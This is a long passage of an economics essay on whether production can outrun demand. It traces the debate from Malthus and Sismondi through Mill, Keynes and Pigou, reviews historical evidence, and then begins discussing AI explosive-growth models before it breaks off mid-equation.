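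Malthus and Sismondi argued that capital exists to make consumer goods, so the amount of useful capital depends on how much people consume. Saving adds to capital but reduces consumption. Suppose it takes $3 of plant to make $1 of consumer goods a year. A country that earns $100, consumes $90 and invests $10 adds enough plant to make about $3.30 more of consumer goods a year, which it can sell if consumption grows by just under 4%. If it consumes $80 and invests $20, it adds enough plant to make about $6.70 more, and consumption has to grow by over 8% to keep all the plant in use.

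This version partly avoids Ricardo's objection, because the savings are spent on building the plant and the glut comes later, when the plant starts producing. But firms could use the extra plant to make other plant, which is why Tugan-Baranovsky denied that consumption had to keep up. Cheaper borrowing could also lead firms to use more plant for each unit of consumer goods.

Hobson objected only to excessive saving. In *The Economics of Unemployment* he argued for a sound ratio between spending and saving, and he thought wartime spending had been too high relative to saving. His half of Hobson and Durbin's *Underconsumption* (1933) adds that the right proportion changes with people's tastes and technology. He blamed excessive saving largely on inequality, because the rich save income they have no pressing wish to spend. This connects Malthus's savers with Sismondi's poor workers, since low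 wages both limit workers' consumption and raise the incomes of people who save more.

Hobson also examined the claim that machines create as many jobs as they destroy. In an 1893 article he pointed out that making and running a machine must take less labour than the machine replaces, since otherwise nobody would save money by using it. Whether the claim is true therefore depends on how much more people buy when prices fall.

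None of these writers had a theory of interest rates that could explain why cheaper borrowing would not turn unwanted savings into investment. Their arguments therefore need further assumptions:

| | Who spends too little | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Malthus | Owners, who would rather save than consume | For growth to stall, investment must stop paying. For workers to lose their jobs, owners must also leave savings idle, and wages must not adjust quickly. |
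| Sismondi | Workers, whose wages fall behind what they make | Owners neither consume nor invest what workers lose, or labour and capital move so slowly that the losses last for years. |
| Mummery and Hobson | Savers, especially the rich | Firms build plant faster than consumption grows, and they cannot keep the extra plant busy by making more plant. |

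## How did economists settle the dispute?

Malthus's and Sismondi's arguments both depended on people leaving savings unspent, but neither man explained why they would. James Mill's son, John Stuart Mill, supplied much of the explanation in his essay *Of the Influence of Consumption on Production*. He wrote it in his early twenties but did not publish it until 1844, in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy*, whose preface dates it to 1829 or 1830.

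### Mill on selling without buying

Mill agreed with his father that consumption never needs encouragement, but he noticed that the usual argument for this view also implied something every shopkeeper knows is false. If a buyer only swaps money for goods of equal value, and someone else would have bought the goods anyway, then a shopkeeper gains nothing from having customers.

Mill thought economists had overlooked the time that goods spend on the shelf. A weaver with a full warehouse has to wait for his cloth to sell before he can hire people to make more. If goods took as long to sell as to make, half the country's capital would be idle at any moment. Mill pointed out that shopkeepers pay high rents on busy streets because they expect to sell faster there. Most businesses could therefore produce more if they had more customers, and an extra customer can raise a country's output as long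 as he doesn't take his business from another seller.

He then turned to the claim that every seller is also a buyer. He wrote that nobody can dispute this under barter, because handing over corn and receiving cloth are a single act. Money separates the sale from the purchase, so a person can sell today and buy a year later. At times, nearly everyone may want to sell quickly and put off buying. All goods are then in excess compared with money, because people who expect sudden demands for payment "liked better to possess money than any other commodity".

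Mill argued that a fall in all prices can hurt sellers even if a bushel of corn still buys as much cloth, because people expect prices to recover. Anyone who has to sell at the low price loses when they do, so those who can wait hold on to their goods, and their capital stays idle.

Mill still thought a general glut could only be temporary, because people who have sold without buying "will certainly buy at last", and trade will then be unusually brisk. He also argued that as long as anybody lacks luxuries and would work for them, capital can employ those people to make them. He called the fear of accumulating too much capital chimerical.

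Mill overstated both reasons. If a weaver puts off buying a coat and loses his job because everyone else has done the same, he may never buy it. The argument about luxuries covers only people whose work is worth paying for. Mill wrote that many people want goods but have nothing to give in exchange, and he thought the remedy was to help them become producers. That remedy would fail if machines did all the work more cheaply.

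### Walras's law, and two versions of Say's

A century later, economists restated Mill's point in algebra. In 1942 the Polish economist Oskar Lange gave the name Walras's law to a result he found in the work of Léon Walras, a nineteenth-century French economist. For an economy with n things to trade, one of which is money, it reads

p₁(D₁ − S₁) + p₂(D₂ − S₂) + … + pₙ(Dₙ − Sₙ) = 0

where p is the price of each thing, D is the quantity people want to acquire and S is the quantity they offer. The price of money is 1. The law holds because anyone who plans to acquire something also plans to hand over something of the same value. It holds at any set of prices, including prices at which many goods go unsold.

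Suppose a village makes $50 worth of corn and $50 worth of cloth a year. The villagers have become nervous, so they plan to buy only $90 worth of goods and keep the other $10.

| | Offered | Wanted | Wanted minus offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | $50 | $45 | −$5 |
| Cloth | $50 | $45 | −$5 |
| All goods | $100 | $90 | −$10 |
| Money | $90 | $100 | +$10 |
| Everything | $190 | $190 | $0 |

The money row follows from the goods rows. Buyers offer $90 for goods and sellers ask $100 for them, so sellers want $10 more than buyers plan to spend. In a partial glut, the village might have $10 too much corn and $10 too little cloth, so the money row would be zero.

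Lange defined Say's law as the claim that the row for all goods is zero whatever prices are, which means that people never want more or less money than they have. Gary Becker and William Baumol called this claim Say's identity in a 1952 article, which also appeared in Spanish as *La teoría monetaria clásica*. They showed that if the identity held and every price doubled, people would buy and sell the same quantities and would not feel short of cash, so nothing in the economy would determine whether corn costs $1 or $1,000. The identity therefore contradicts the theory that the quantity of money governs the price level. Lange and the Israeli economist Don Patinkin accused the classical economists of believing both.

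Becker and Baumol used the name Say's equality for a different claim, which they thought most classical writers held. Under Say's equality, goods and money can be out of balance for a while, but prices then move until the two balance again. Suppose the villagers have $50 in cash, and the amount they want to hold rises from 50% of a year's sales to 60%. At the old prices a year's sales are worth $100, so they want $60, which is the source of the missing $10. If prices and wages fall by a sixth, a year's sales are worth about $83, and 60% of that is $50. The villagers then have as much cash as they want, and they buy all the goods again.

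To support this reading, Becker and Baumol quoted McCulloch, who allowed that a sudden fall in the quantity of money could glut the market. James Mill's wording fitted the identity better, although they thought he might have assumed that prices would adjust. They found all the pieces of the argument in John Stuart Mill's essay and wondered why much of the later literature, including their own paper, had needed to be written.

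Prices don't have to make the whole adjustment if banks can issue money. *Say's Law and the Classical Theory of Depressions* (2019) argues that when banks supply money competitively, people can want to hold more money without goods going unsold. In the village, a bank could lend the $10 in new notes. As with Say's substitutes for coin, this works only if somebody wants to borrow and banks are willing to lend, which they may not be in a panic.

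If the classical economists believed the equality, then they and their critics disagreed mainly about how well and how quickly prices adjust.

### Keynes on saving and investment

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes argued that output falls when people spend too little, and that nothing guarantees it will recover on its own.

Keynes began with saving. A family that gives up a $1,000 holiday takes $1,000 of sales away from hotels and airlines. It doesn't order anything for next year instead, so firms have no new reason to build. He wrote that economists who treated saving and investing as the same act were deceived by "an optical illusion", because the motives behind the two have no simple connection. Ricardo would have replied that the family lends the money to someone who spends it, and that interest rates fall until somebody borrows. Keynes thought interest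 rates also depend on how badly people want to hold money, so they might not fall far enough.

In that case income has to fall. Suppose an economy can produce $100 a year. Households spend $10 whatever they earn, plus 80 cents of every dollar of income, so at full output they consume $90 and save $10. As long as firms want to invest $10, everything sells. Then firms lose confidence and want to invest only $6.

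| Output and income | Consumption | Saving | Planned investment | Unsold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $90 | $10 | $6 | $4 |
| $96 | $86.80 | $9.20 | $6 | $3.20 |
| $92.80 | $84.24 | $8.56 | $6 | $2.56 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| $80 | $74 | $6 | $6 | $0 |

Firms cut output by whatever they failed to sell, which lowers incomes and therefore sales. The decline stops at $80, where households are poor enough to save only the $6 that firms want to invest. Firms now sell everything they make, so none has a reason to hire, even though a fifth of the economy is idle. Malthus could point to slumps but lacked this explanation of how demand came to be too low, which Keynes thought was why he lost the argument to Ricardo.

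A $4 cut in investment has reduced output by $20. Keynes called this ratio the multiplier and credited the idea to his colleague Richard Kahn. It equals

1 / (1 − marginal propensity to consume)

which is 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 here. On the island with the jar it was about 1.7.

Keynes gave an example in which people consume nine-tenths of any extra income and the multiplier is 10. For a typical modern economy without foreign trade, he guessed a little under 5. Trade lowers the figure because some of the spending goes abroad. If people spend 80 cents of each extra dollar and a fifth of that goes on imports, only 64 cents stay at home, and the multiplier drops from 5 to about 2.8. Government borrowing to support the unemployed lowers it too, because people on relief cut their spending less when they lose work. With both effects, Keynes thought the multiplier might be only 2 or 3. He warned that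 a government that hires 100,000 people for public works can't simply multiply that number to find the total gain in jobs, because its borrowing may raise interest rates or alarm investors.

The same arithmetic applies when households try to save more. Suppose firms still want to invest $10, but households cut the fixed part of their spending from $10 to $6. Income again falls to $80, and at that income households save $10, as they did before. Ricardo was right that saving ends up equal to investment, but here that happens because people have become poorer.

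Keynes expected the problem to worsen as countries grew richer. If the economy above could produce $200, households would consume $170, and firms would have to invest 15% of output to keep everyone at work, up from 10%. A rich country also already has a lot of capital, he argued, so good investments are harder to find. This is Malthus's worry about growth with a clearer mechanism, and it would matter a lot if AI multiplied what an economy could produce. But the required share rises in this example only because the fixed $10 of consumption becomes a smaller part of income as income grows. In the 1940s the economist Simon Kuznets found that American households had consumed a roughly constant share of their income over many decades of growth. If consumption keeps pace with income, a richer country doesn't need to invest a larger share of its output.

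### Pigou's reply

The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou, one of Keynes's main targets, answered him in 1943. When prices fall, the money that people already hold buys more. This makes them richer, so they spend more, and if prices fall far enough, they will buy everything the economy can make. As Becker and Baumol noted, this "Pigou effect" is closely related to Say's equality.

The logic is sound, but the effect may be very weak. Take the economy stuck at $80, and measure everything at the original prices. To return to full output, households have to consume $4 more than they otherwise would. Suppose they hold $50 in cash and spend 5 cents a year out of each extra dollar of wealth. They would need to be $80 richer, so prices would have to fall by 62% for their $50 to buy what $130 used to buy.

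Long before that, debts would cause trouble, because what people owe doesn't fall with prices. A firm that owed one year's sales would owe 2.6 years' sales after such a fall. Lenders gain what borrowers lose, but borrowers usually cut their spending by more than lenders raise theirs, and some borrowers go bankrupt. Most money in a modern economy is bank deposits, which are backed by loans to other people. When prices fall, depositors gain and the banks' borrowers lose the same amount, so only cash and other government money make the private sector richer overall. Pigou himself later described such cases as academic exercises.

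The way prices reach the lower level also matters. If people expect wages and prices to keep falling, they put off spending. Keynes argued that a slow fall in wages would discourage investment and might not make labour cheaper relative to the goods workers produce. He thought lower wages and prices could reduce interest rates because people would need less money, but a central bank could do the same more safely by creating money. Robinson, in *Introduction to the Theory of Employment*, summarised this part of his theory as the claim that wage cuts lower prices, make debts heavier and discourage investment.

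Wages are slow to fall anyway, as Malthus had told Ricardo. Workers in one trade have good reason to resist pay cuts, because they can't count on rents and prices elsewhere falling when their pay does. Firms that still pay the same wages can't cut prices far without making losses, so prices fall too little for Pigou's effect to do much.

Sticky wages therefore weaken the effect by keeping prices too high for people's cash to go further. Heavy debts weaken it when wages are flexible, because prices may then fall fast enough to ruin borrowers. In 1934, Lange believed that capitalism was failing because monopolies kept prices from adjusting. According to Rubin, in *Oskar Lange's Conversion to Keynesian Economics*, he had accepted by the mid-1940s that wage cuts could not restore full employment, and he became more hopeful about what governments could do.

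### The working settlement

By the 1950s most economists had adopted a compromise. Over a few years, total spending can fall below what an economy can produce, so slumps happen and people lose their jobs through no fault of their own. Over decades, output depends on workers, capital and technology. Malthus and Sismondi had been right that sales can fall short everywhere at once, and Say and Ricardo that markets have no fixed size.

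Policy can return an economy from a short-run slump to its long-run output. In the economy stuck at $80, the central bank can lower interest rates to the natural rate, at which firms want to invest $10 again, or the government can borrow $4 of savings and spend it. Either way, output returns to $100 without wages having to fall. Economists still disagree about how well governments do this, how large the multiplier is, and how fast an economy would recover if left alone.

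The settlement gave growth theorists a reason to ignore demand. If central banks and governments keep spending close to potential output, economists can assume that people invest what they save when estimating how rich a country will be in thirty years. Robert Solow made that assumption in his 1956 growth model, and most growth models since have made it too. It is reasonable for an economy that policy keeps near full employment, so it depends on policy as much as on markets.

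Slumps and growth are also less separate than the compromise implies. In a long slump, firms put off replacing machines, and workers who are unemployed for years lose skills, so potential output falls. The output gap then closes partly because the economy can no longer produce as much.

### Secular stagnation

The American economist Alvin Hansen doubted that recoveries could be relied on at all. In an address published in 1939, when the United States had been in and out of depression for a decade, he described "sick recoveries which die in their infancy" and called this secular stagnation, with "secular" meaning long-lasting.

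Hansen argued that investment had rested on population growth, new territory and new inventions. A growing population needs more houses, and settlers need railways. By the 1930s the birth rate had dropped and the frontier had closed, so invention would have to support investment almost alone. He thought this would require great new industries like cars and electricity. People would go on saving as before, so without such industries each recovery would run out of investment before it reached full employment.

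His forecast failed, at least for the following decades. War spending ended the depression, the birth rate rose sharply, and Americans built suburbs and motorways. This counts heavily against his timing, but somewhat less against the mechanism, since the investment he expected to be missing appeared.

Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived the idea in 2013. The Federal Reserve had held its interest rate near zero since December 2008, and the recovery was still slow. Summers suggested that the natural rate had fallen too low for the central bank to reach. Interest rates have a lower bound because cash pays no interest, so savers would withdraw their money if banks charged them much to hold deposits. Storing cash is a nuisance, so some European central banks could set their rates a little below zero, but none went below minus 1%.

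Suppose firms in the $100 economy will invest the necessary $10 only if the real interest rate is minus 3%, and each percentage point above that reduces investment by $1. With inflation at 2%, the central bank can lower the real rate only to minus 2%, so firms invest $9 and, with a multiplier of 5, output settles at $95. If the weak economy then drags inflation down to zero, the lowest possible real rate rises to zero, investment falls to $7 and output drops to $85. Say's equality relies on falling prices to end a glut, but here lower inflation makes the glut worse, which can push inflation down further. This is why economists often recommend government spending or a higher inflation target at the lower bound. Fornaro and Wolf's AI slump can run into the same limit.

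The years since 2013 give mixed evidence. US unemployment fell to about 3.5% in 2019, which is hard to call stagnation, but it took a decade of low interest rates and a large budget deficit. After the pandemic, inflation surged and the Federal Reserve raised its rate above 5% without causing a deep recession, which suggests the natural rate was not stuck below the bound. Still, the estimates that Cho and Williams use suggest the natural rate is now about 1%, so with 2% inflation the normal policy rate would be only about 3%. The Federal Reserve has often cut by around five points to fight a recession, so it could easily reach the bound in the next one.

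People also use Hansen's phrase "secular stagnation" to mean different things, and Eichengreen warned in *Secular Stagnation* (2015) that competing definitions make it harder to learn from history. Some economists mean that spending falls short of potential output for years. Others, such as Robert Gordon, mean that potential output itself grows slowly because inventions have become less useful. Government borrowing could help with weak spending but would do little to produce better inventions. A burst of AI progress would directly address Gordon's concern about inventions but leave Hansen's concern about spending unresolved.

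### Did Keynes misread Say?

Some economists think Keynes won by arguing against a doctrine that nobody had held. FEE's *Say's Law Is Back* (1999) reviews a book by the Australian economist Steven Kates, who wrote that Keynes "misunderstood and misrepresented Say's Law". Thomas Sowell had argued in a 1972 history of the law that its defenders used one name for several propositions, some of which are true. One is that producing a given output generates enough income to buy it.

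The critics have a good case about John Stuart Mill. Keynes quoted a passage from *Principles of Political Economy* in which Mill argued that all sellers are inevitably buyers and that doubling a country's output also doubles its purchasing power. But as Becker and Baumol pointed out, Mill went on in the same chapter to describe commercial crises in which there is too little money. Mill was not the only economist to treat money this way before Keynes. In the 1920s, Friedrich Hayek, later one of Keynes's best-known opponents, was already calling money a "loose joint" between supply and demand, according to Uneasy Money's *A Primer on Say's Law and Walras's Law* (2020).

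Grieve defends Keynes by arguing that he was wrong about the letter of Mill's text but right about its substance. This defense has some merit. Mill recognized that people could delay their purchases, but he didn't see that the delay could lower incomes and leave people unable to buy. He expected the postponed spending to return by itself, but an economy stuck at $80 has no postponed spending to bring back.

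Say is harder to judge. An abstract titled *Say's Law of Markets* holds that the classical economists were asking whether capitalism could absorb ever more output, not trying to explain business cycles. Say's comparison of France across four centuries fits that reading. But according to Econlib's *Jean-Baptiste Say*, he also denied that overproduction could happen in the short run, and Malthus and Keynes were right to attack him for it. Baumol (1999), in *Retrospectives*, took a middle position. He reported general agreement that Keynes "did not get it quite right", and he found no contemporary who credited Say with thinking of the law first.

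None of this supports the claim that a general glut is impossible. If Say and Mill held only the weaker version, they agreed with Keynes that spending can fall short, but they were too confident about how quickly it recovers. Kates goes further and rejects the Keynesian account of recessions, but Keynes's misquotation in 1936 is not evidence about what causes unemployment.

### The conditions for a lasting glut

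For a general glut to persist for many years, all of these things have to be true at once:

- At full output, people want to save more than firms want to invest, and the cause persists. A panic is too brief, but an ageing population or a lasting shift of income towards heavy savers could be enough.
- Interest rates don't fall to the natural rate, either because the lower bound stops them or because the central bank keeps them too high.
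- Falling wages and prices don't fill the gap. They may hardly fall, or they may fall and hurt borrowers and investors more than they help people who hold cash.
- The government neither borrows and spends the extra savings nor moves enough income to people who would spend it.
- Foreigners don't buy the surplus, which is always true for the world as a whole.

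## Has production ever outrun demand?

Production has outrun demand many times for a year or two, and in the 1930s it did so for about a decade. Malthus and Sismondi feared a worse shortage of buyers, one that would hold growth back for as long as owners saved too much or workers earned too little. Britain is a good place to look for such a shortage because they were arguing mostly about Britain and economic historians have estimated its annual output.

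### Britain after 1815

In *British business cycles, 1270–1870* (2025), Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues fitted a smooth trend through Britain's annual output and measured how far each year was above or below it. Output was 6.1% above trend in 1815, the last year of the war with Napoleon, and 5.4% below it in 1819. It was back on trend in 1820, and the worst of the slump was already over when Malthus published his *Principles* that April. Output was 3.9% above trend in 1825, and it grew by more than 2% a year in every decade from the 1820s to 1870.

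Spending had dropped sharply after the war. The government cut its spending, excluding interest payments, by 67% between 1814 and 1817, according to a Cato Institute article on Lord Liverpool, then prime minister. It then prepared to make the pound convertible into gold at the pre-war rate, and prices fell by 28% between 1818 and 1821. More than 100 banks failed in 1815–16, according to *A History of UK Banking Crises* by the British research institute NIESR. The harvest of 1816 also failed, after a volcano in Indonesia filled the sky with dust, but Broadberry and colleagues think this mattered less than the financial and commercial disruption.

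This looks like a spending shortfall of the kind John Stuart Mill described ten years later. It is weaker evidence for Malthus's explanation, that owners were saving too much. The government stopped paying many soldiers and other unproductive consumers, whose spending Malthus had recommended, but it cut its non-interest spending by another 8.5% by 1825 and growth picked up anyway. Malthus could have answered that holders of government debt, whom he also counted as unproductive consumers, did well because falling prices made their interest worth more.

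Ricardo's explanation, that capital was in the wrong trades, is harder to dismiss. The Cato article reports that the downturn of 1819 hit mainly the manufacturing districts of northern England and west-central Scotland, which sounds like a partial glut. The article takes this as a sign that credit had seized up there, and figures for the whole economy can't show which explanation is right. The sources also disagree on which downturn was worse. The article says 1816–17, while the estimates by Broadberry and colleagues put the low point in 1819.

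Comparing output with its trend could also miss a very long glut, because the trend follows actual output. If a lack of buyers had held Britain back for thirty years, the trend would have sunk too, and no single year would have looked unusual. Wages, profits and investment are a better guide to whether that happened.

### Engels' pause

British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. In *Engels’ pause*, Allen (2009) named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described English workers' condition in the 1840s. Workers were getting a shrinking share of what they produced, as Sismondi had warned.

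| | Late 18th century | Mid-19th century |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | about 60% | about 50% |
| Share of profits | about 20% | over 40% |
| Investment as a share of output | about 6% (in 1760) | about 11% (1830s and 1840s) |
| Yearly profit on capital, before depreciation | about 10% | over 20% |

The return on capital doubled, though profits should have suffered if Sismondi was right that poor workers leave goods unsold. Mummery and Hobson's worry about surplus plant doesn't fit the evidence either, because investment nearly doubled as a share of output and the new plant earned more than the old.

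The table also indicates roughly who bought what the workers couldn't. Rent fell as a share of income, so the combined share of landlords and capitalists rose only from about 40% to 50%. Household budgets suggest that workers saved almost nothing. Leaving aside government and foreign trade, owners must therefore have invested about half of their extra ten points and consumed the other half. Allen estimated that capitalists invested nearly 20% of their income and landlords nearly 14%. Because income moved towards capitalists, the change in shares alone would have raised investment from about 6.7% of output to 9.2%.

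Allen's explanation is that new technology needed a lot of capital. Factories needed machines, and every worker who moved to a town needed housing and streets. Owners could do little to substitute labour for capital, so capital was scarce and profitable, and they reinvested part of the profits. By the middle of the century they had built enough capital to meet these needs. Between 1840 and 1900, wages rose by 123% and output per worker by 90%.

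Allen's model cannot rule out weak demand, since it assumes that owners invest whatever they save and that output equals what the economy can produce. But it reproduces the timing of the changes in wages and profits quite well, so weak demand isn't needed to explain those changes. Historians also dispute the facts. The economic historian Gregory Clark thinks wages rose faster and output grew more slowly than Allen does, so that workers gained the most. At current prices, the labour share fell only from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. Other historians blame poor wages on war, bad harvests and the Corn Laws, which kept out cheap grain.

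Slumps still happened within these decades. Output was 5.6% below trend in 1842, but 4.6% above trend three years later. Some workers never recovered. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy 2025) retells Engels's account of the weavers. Machines made yarn cheap, so people bought more cloth and weavers' wages rose. Then power looms took over weaving, and hand-loom weavers worked up to 18 hours a day for collapsing pay. Sismondi was right that labour could take a generation to leave a dying trade, but the total market for goods kept growing in the meantime.

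### Falling prices from 1873 to 1896

Output grew between 1873 and 1896, which seems to count against a glut, although prices fell in most industrial countries and early historians called those years a "great depression".

Bordo, Landon Lane and Redish (2004), in *Good versus Bad Deflation*, tried to separate the causes of falling prices in the United States, Britain and Germany between 1880 and 1913. They assumed that under the gold standard, cheaper production could lower prices only temporarily, because a country with cheap goods would sell more abroad, gold would flow in, and prices would rise again. On that assumption, they found that both improved supply and a shortage of money pushed prices down, and that the shortage did little harm to output. The result depends heavily on the assumption, and three countries over 34 years are a small sample. There were also severe recessions in the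 early 1890s, and American and British growth picked up slightly once new gold discoveries ended the deflation.

A much larger comparison gives a similar picture. Borio, Erdem and colleagues (2015), in *The costs of deflations*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, covered up to 38 economies from 1870 to 2013. They compared yearly growth in output per head when consumer prices fell and when they rose:

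| | Prices falling | Prices rising |
|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| 1920–28 | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| 1929–38 | −0.8% | 3.5% |
| 1947–2013 | 3.2% | 2.7% |

Only the interwar years show a clear gap, and most of it comes from the 1930s. Kehoe and Atkeson (2004), in *Deflation and Depression*, had already reported almost no link between deflation and depression outside the 1930s in data for 17 countries. They divided each country's history into five-year periods and counted a depression whenever average output growth over a period was negative. Mises Daily's *Deflation and Depression*, a summary from a free-market institute, gives the counts excluding 1929–34. Prices fell in 73 periods, 65 of which had no depression, and 21 of the 29 depressions happened without falling prices.

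These counts are less decisive than they look, because a sharp two-year slump followed by a quick recovery disappears from a five-year average, and most spending shortfalls follow that pattern. Kehoe and Atkeson also warned that they had not controlled for other factors. A later working paper, *Moderate inflation and the deflation-depression link*, treated high inflation separately, since it tends to go with slow growth. Between falling prices and moderate inflation, growth was higher where inflation was higher.

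Falling prices are poor evidence of a glut, because prices also fall when goods get cheaper to make. Deflation can still do harm, and whether it does depends almost entirely on why prices are falling and how much people owe.

### The 1930s

The Great Depression is the clearest general glut on record. US output fell by almost a third between 1929 and 1933, and unemployment rose from 3% to 25%. Under Say's equality, lower prices should have restored demand. Consumer prices fell by almost a quarter and hourly manufacturing pay by about a fifth, yet there were still far too few buyers. Because pay fell by less than prices, workers became slightly more expensive to hire, but such a small change in real pay cannot easily explain so large a fall in output.

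Other countries did better than the United States. Borio and colleagues found that output in the median country of their sample fell by about 7%. By 1938, output per head there was about 12% above its 1929 level, while in the United States it was still 11% below. The size of the glut therefore varied a great deal among countries with access to much the same technology.

Productivity grew quickly over the same period. The economist Alexander Field argued in 2003 that the 1930s were the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century in the United States. He estimated that output per unit of labour and capital combined rose by about 2.3% a year between 1929 and 1941, compared with about 2% in the 1920s. New roads made trucking and distribution cheaper, and manufacturers spent more on research. By 1941, private firms outside farming produced roughly a third more than in 1929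 with about the same hours of work.

Rising productivity made the slump harder to escape. If output per hour grows by 2.3% a year for twelve years, people have to buy 31% more to keep everyone's hours unchanged. If sales had only returned to their 1929 level after those twelve years, firms would have needed 24% fewer hours of work. That helps explain why US unemployment was still about 14% (or 9% if people on government work relief count as employed) in 1937, when output had regained its 1929 level.

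It doesn't follow that machines caused the Depression. Unemployment soared between 1929 and 1933, when measured productivity was falling, and productivity grew fast mostly afterwards. In *Deflation and the International Great Depression*, Cole, Ohanian and Leung (2005) attributed about two thirds of the change in output across countries to productivity and nearly all of the change in prices to money. This challenges the view that a shortage of spending was the main cause. But weak demand can also lower measured productivity, because a firm that loses customers often keeps staff and machines that it isn't fully using. The American recovery fits the spending explanation better. Output grew by more than 8% a year on average from 1933, when the country left the gold standard, to 1937.

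### Booms that overbuilt

The Depression followed a boom in electrification. The BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) groups that boom with the canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway mania of the 1840s and the internet boom of the late 1990s. Each began with a real breakthrough, attracted more capital than the returns could justify, and ended in falling investment and a recession. The BIS sees a resemblance to current spending on AI.

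These booms look like the surplus of plant that Mummery and Hobson predicted. Firms built track and cable years before there was enough traffic to pay for them. But much of what they built was useful later, so the market had not reached a permanent limit. Investors had misjudged how soon customers would come or which firms would get them.

The recessions also varied widely in severity. British output went from 4.6% above trend in 1845 to 1.7% below it in 1847, a swing just over half the size of the one after 1815. After the internet boom, US output barely fell in 2001, and unemployment rose from about 4% to 6%. The Federal Reserve had cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1% by 2003, whereas in the early 1930s it let thousands of banks fail. Borio and colleagues found that falling property prices did more damage than falling consumer prices, especially when households and firms were deeply in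 debt. The damage from overbuilding seems to depend mainly on who lent the money and how the central bank responds.

### Do better machines cost jobs at first?

Smaller improvements in technology offer another test because they are much more common. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make 10 units a day, and it sells all 1,000. New equipment lets each worker make 10.5. Until the firm lowers its price or its customers get richer, it will still sell only 1,000 units, which about 95 workers can make. If this happens across the economy and the central bank is slow to cut interest rates, better technology lowers total hours worked before it raises output.

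In 1999 the economist Jordi Galí looked for this pattern in US data from 1948 to 1994. He assumed that only technology can change output per hour permanently, which let him separate improvements in technology from other events. Hours worked fell after an improvement, as they did in the other large rich economies he examined, except Japan. Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball (2006) instead corrected productivity figures for the fact that firms work people and machines harder in good times. In the year of an improvement, hours and investment fell and output hardly changed. Over the next few years hours recovered and output rose strongly.

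Economists have challenged these results. Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Robert Vigfusson found in 2003 that hours rise if Galí's method uses the level of hours per person instead of its growth rate. Fernald replied that hours still fall after allowing for the changes in trend productivity growth in the early 1970s and the mid-1990s. V. V. Chari, Patrick Kehoe and Ellen McGrattan tested this kind of method on data simulated from a known model and got misleading answers. Michelle Alexopoulos avoided the problem by counting new books on technology, and found that employment rose after their number increased.

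Even where hours do fall, weak demand may not be the cause. Neville Francis and Valerie Ramey showed that hours can drop without any shortage of customers, because people take time to get used to higher consumption and firms take time to install equipment. At most, this literature suggests that an ordinary improvement in technology may reduce hours for a year or two. These improvements were typically worth a percent or two of output, and the firms that adopted them still needed workers.

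### China

China is the closest modern example of a large economy that produces far more than its households buy. Household consumption fell from about 47% of output in 2000 to about 35% in 2010, one of the lowest shares of any large economy. Output still grew by about 10% a year. Investment rose to well over 40% of output, and exports absorbed much of the rest.

Chinese household consumption still grew by roughly 7% a year while output grew by 10%. Likewise, if AI reduces ordinary people's share of income, the consumer market can still grow as long as total income grows fast enough, so the falling share need not lead to a demand bottleneck.

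China has had more trouble since its housing boom ended in 2021. Producer prices were lower than a year earlier in every month from October 2022 to the end of 2025, and the economy-wide price level fell in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Officially, output still grew by about 5% a year. The surplus on trade in goods reached nearly $1.2 trillion in 2025.

In 2024 Janet Yellen, then US Treasury secretary, complained that subsidies had led Chinese firms to build more capacity for electric cars, batteries and solar panels than the world could absorb. Chinese officials replied that countries export what they make cheaply, and that the world needs more green technology. Both can be right, since a subsidised industry can be efficient and still too large. The Chinese government has since partly conceded the point by campaigning against "involution", its word for ruinous price wars among domestic firms.

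The BIS wrote in June 2026 that strong exports had sustained Chinese growth despite weak demand at home. Exports of more advanced goods grew by 13% in 2025. When US tariffs cut sales to American customers, firms sold more to the rest of Asia, though some of those goods went on to the United States. Investment had also moved from property into advanced manufacturing, which adds to the capacity that other countries complain about.

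A surplus of solar panels is a partial glut, but prices across China's economy fell for three years, which would not have happened if the missing spending had gone elsewhere. China probably has a general shortage of domestic spending, and exports keep it from becoming a slump. China's experience therefore can't show what would happen if households worldwide consumed only 35% or 40% of output, because the world as a whole has nobody to export to.

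### The pattern and its limits

Spending shortfalls recur throughout these cases, and how long they lasted depended a good deal on banks, debts and government policy. But weak demand did not stop growth for generations in any of them, even where workers' share of income fell by ten percentage points. One reason is that owners spent or invested most of what workers lost. Another is that new technology kept creating work, which is why, as Kishtainy points out, two centuries of technological change have not produced ever-rising unemployment.

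The absence isn't conclusive, because economists might mistake such a stall for a shortage of good ideas. The cases also come from economies that grew far more slowly than the rates in forecasts of explosive growth. China, the fastest, grew at about a third of the 30% threshold, and British output per worker grew by only 0.63% a year between 1800 and 1830.

Above all, none of these economies came close to replacing nearly all of its workers. At the low point of Engels' pause, workers still received about half of national income, and owners who built another mill had to hire people to run it. Wages caught up after 1840 because capital became plentiful and labour did not. The British record doesn't show who would buy the output if machines could do nearly all the work.

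## What do forecasts of explosive growth assume about demand?

The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). A chart in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) shows that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Forecasters who think AI could raise growth to 10% or 30% can't reach those rates by extending these trends. They rely on models in which machines take over people's jobs, and most of those models leave out people's decisions about whether to buy what the economy produces.

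### How automation removes diminishing returns

Growth models start from a production function. Here is a simple one:

Y = ½ × √(E × W)

where Y is yearly output, E is the value of equipment and W is the number of workers. With 100 workers and $400 of equipment, output is $100. Doubling both inputs would double output, but owners can't manufacture workers. If they double only the equipment, output rises to $141, and economists call this diminishing returns.

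Suppose people invest a fifth of output, and a twentieth of the equipment wears out each year. With $400 of equipment, investment and wear are both $20, so the economy stops growing. With $800, investment would be $28 and wear would be $40, so the stock would shrink back toward $400.

Now someone invents a robot that can do any worker's job and costs 25 cents, half of what a worker earns in a year. W counts robots as well as people, and owners can manufacture robots. Once they have divided their capital between equipment and robots in the most productive way, the same equation reduces to

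Y = ½ × K + ⅛ × L

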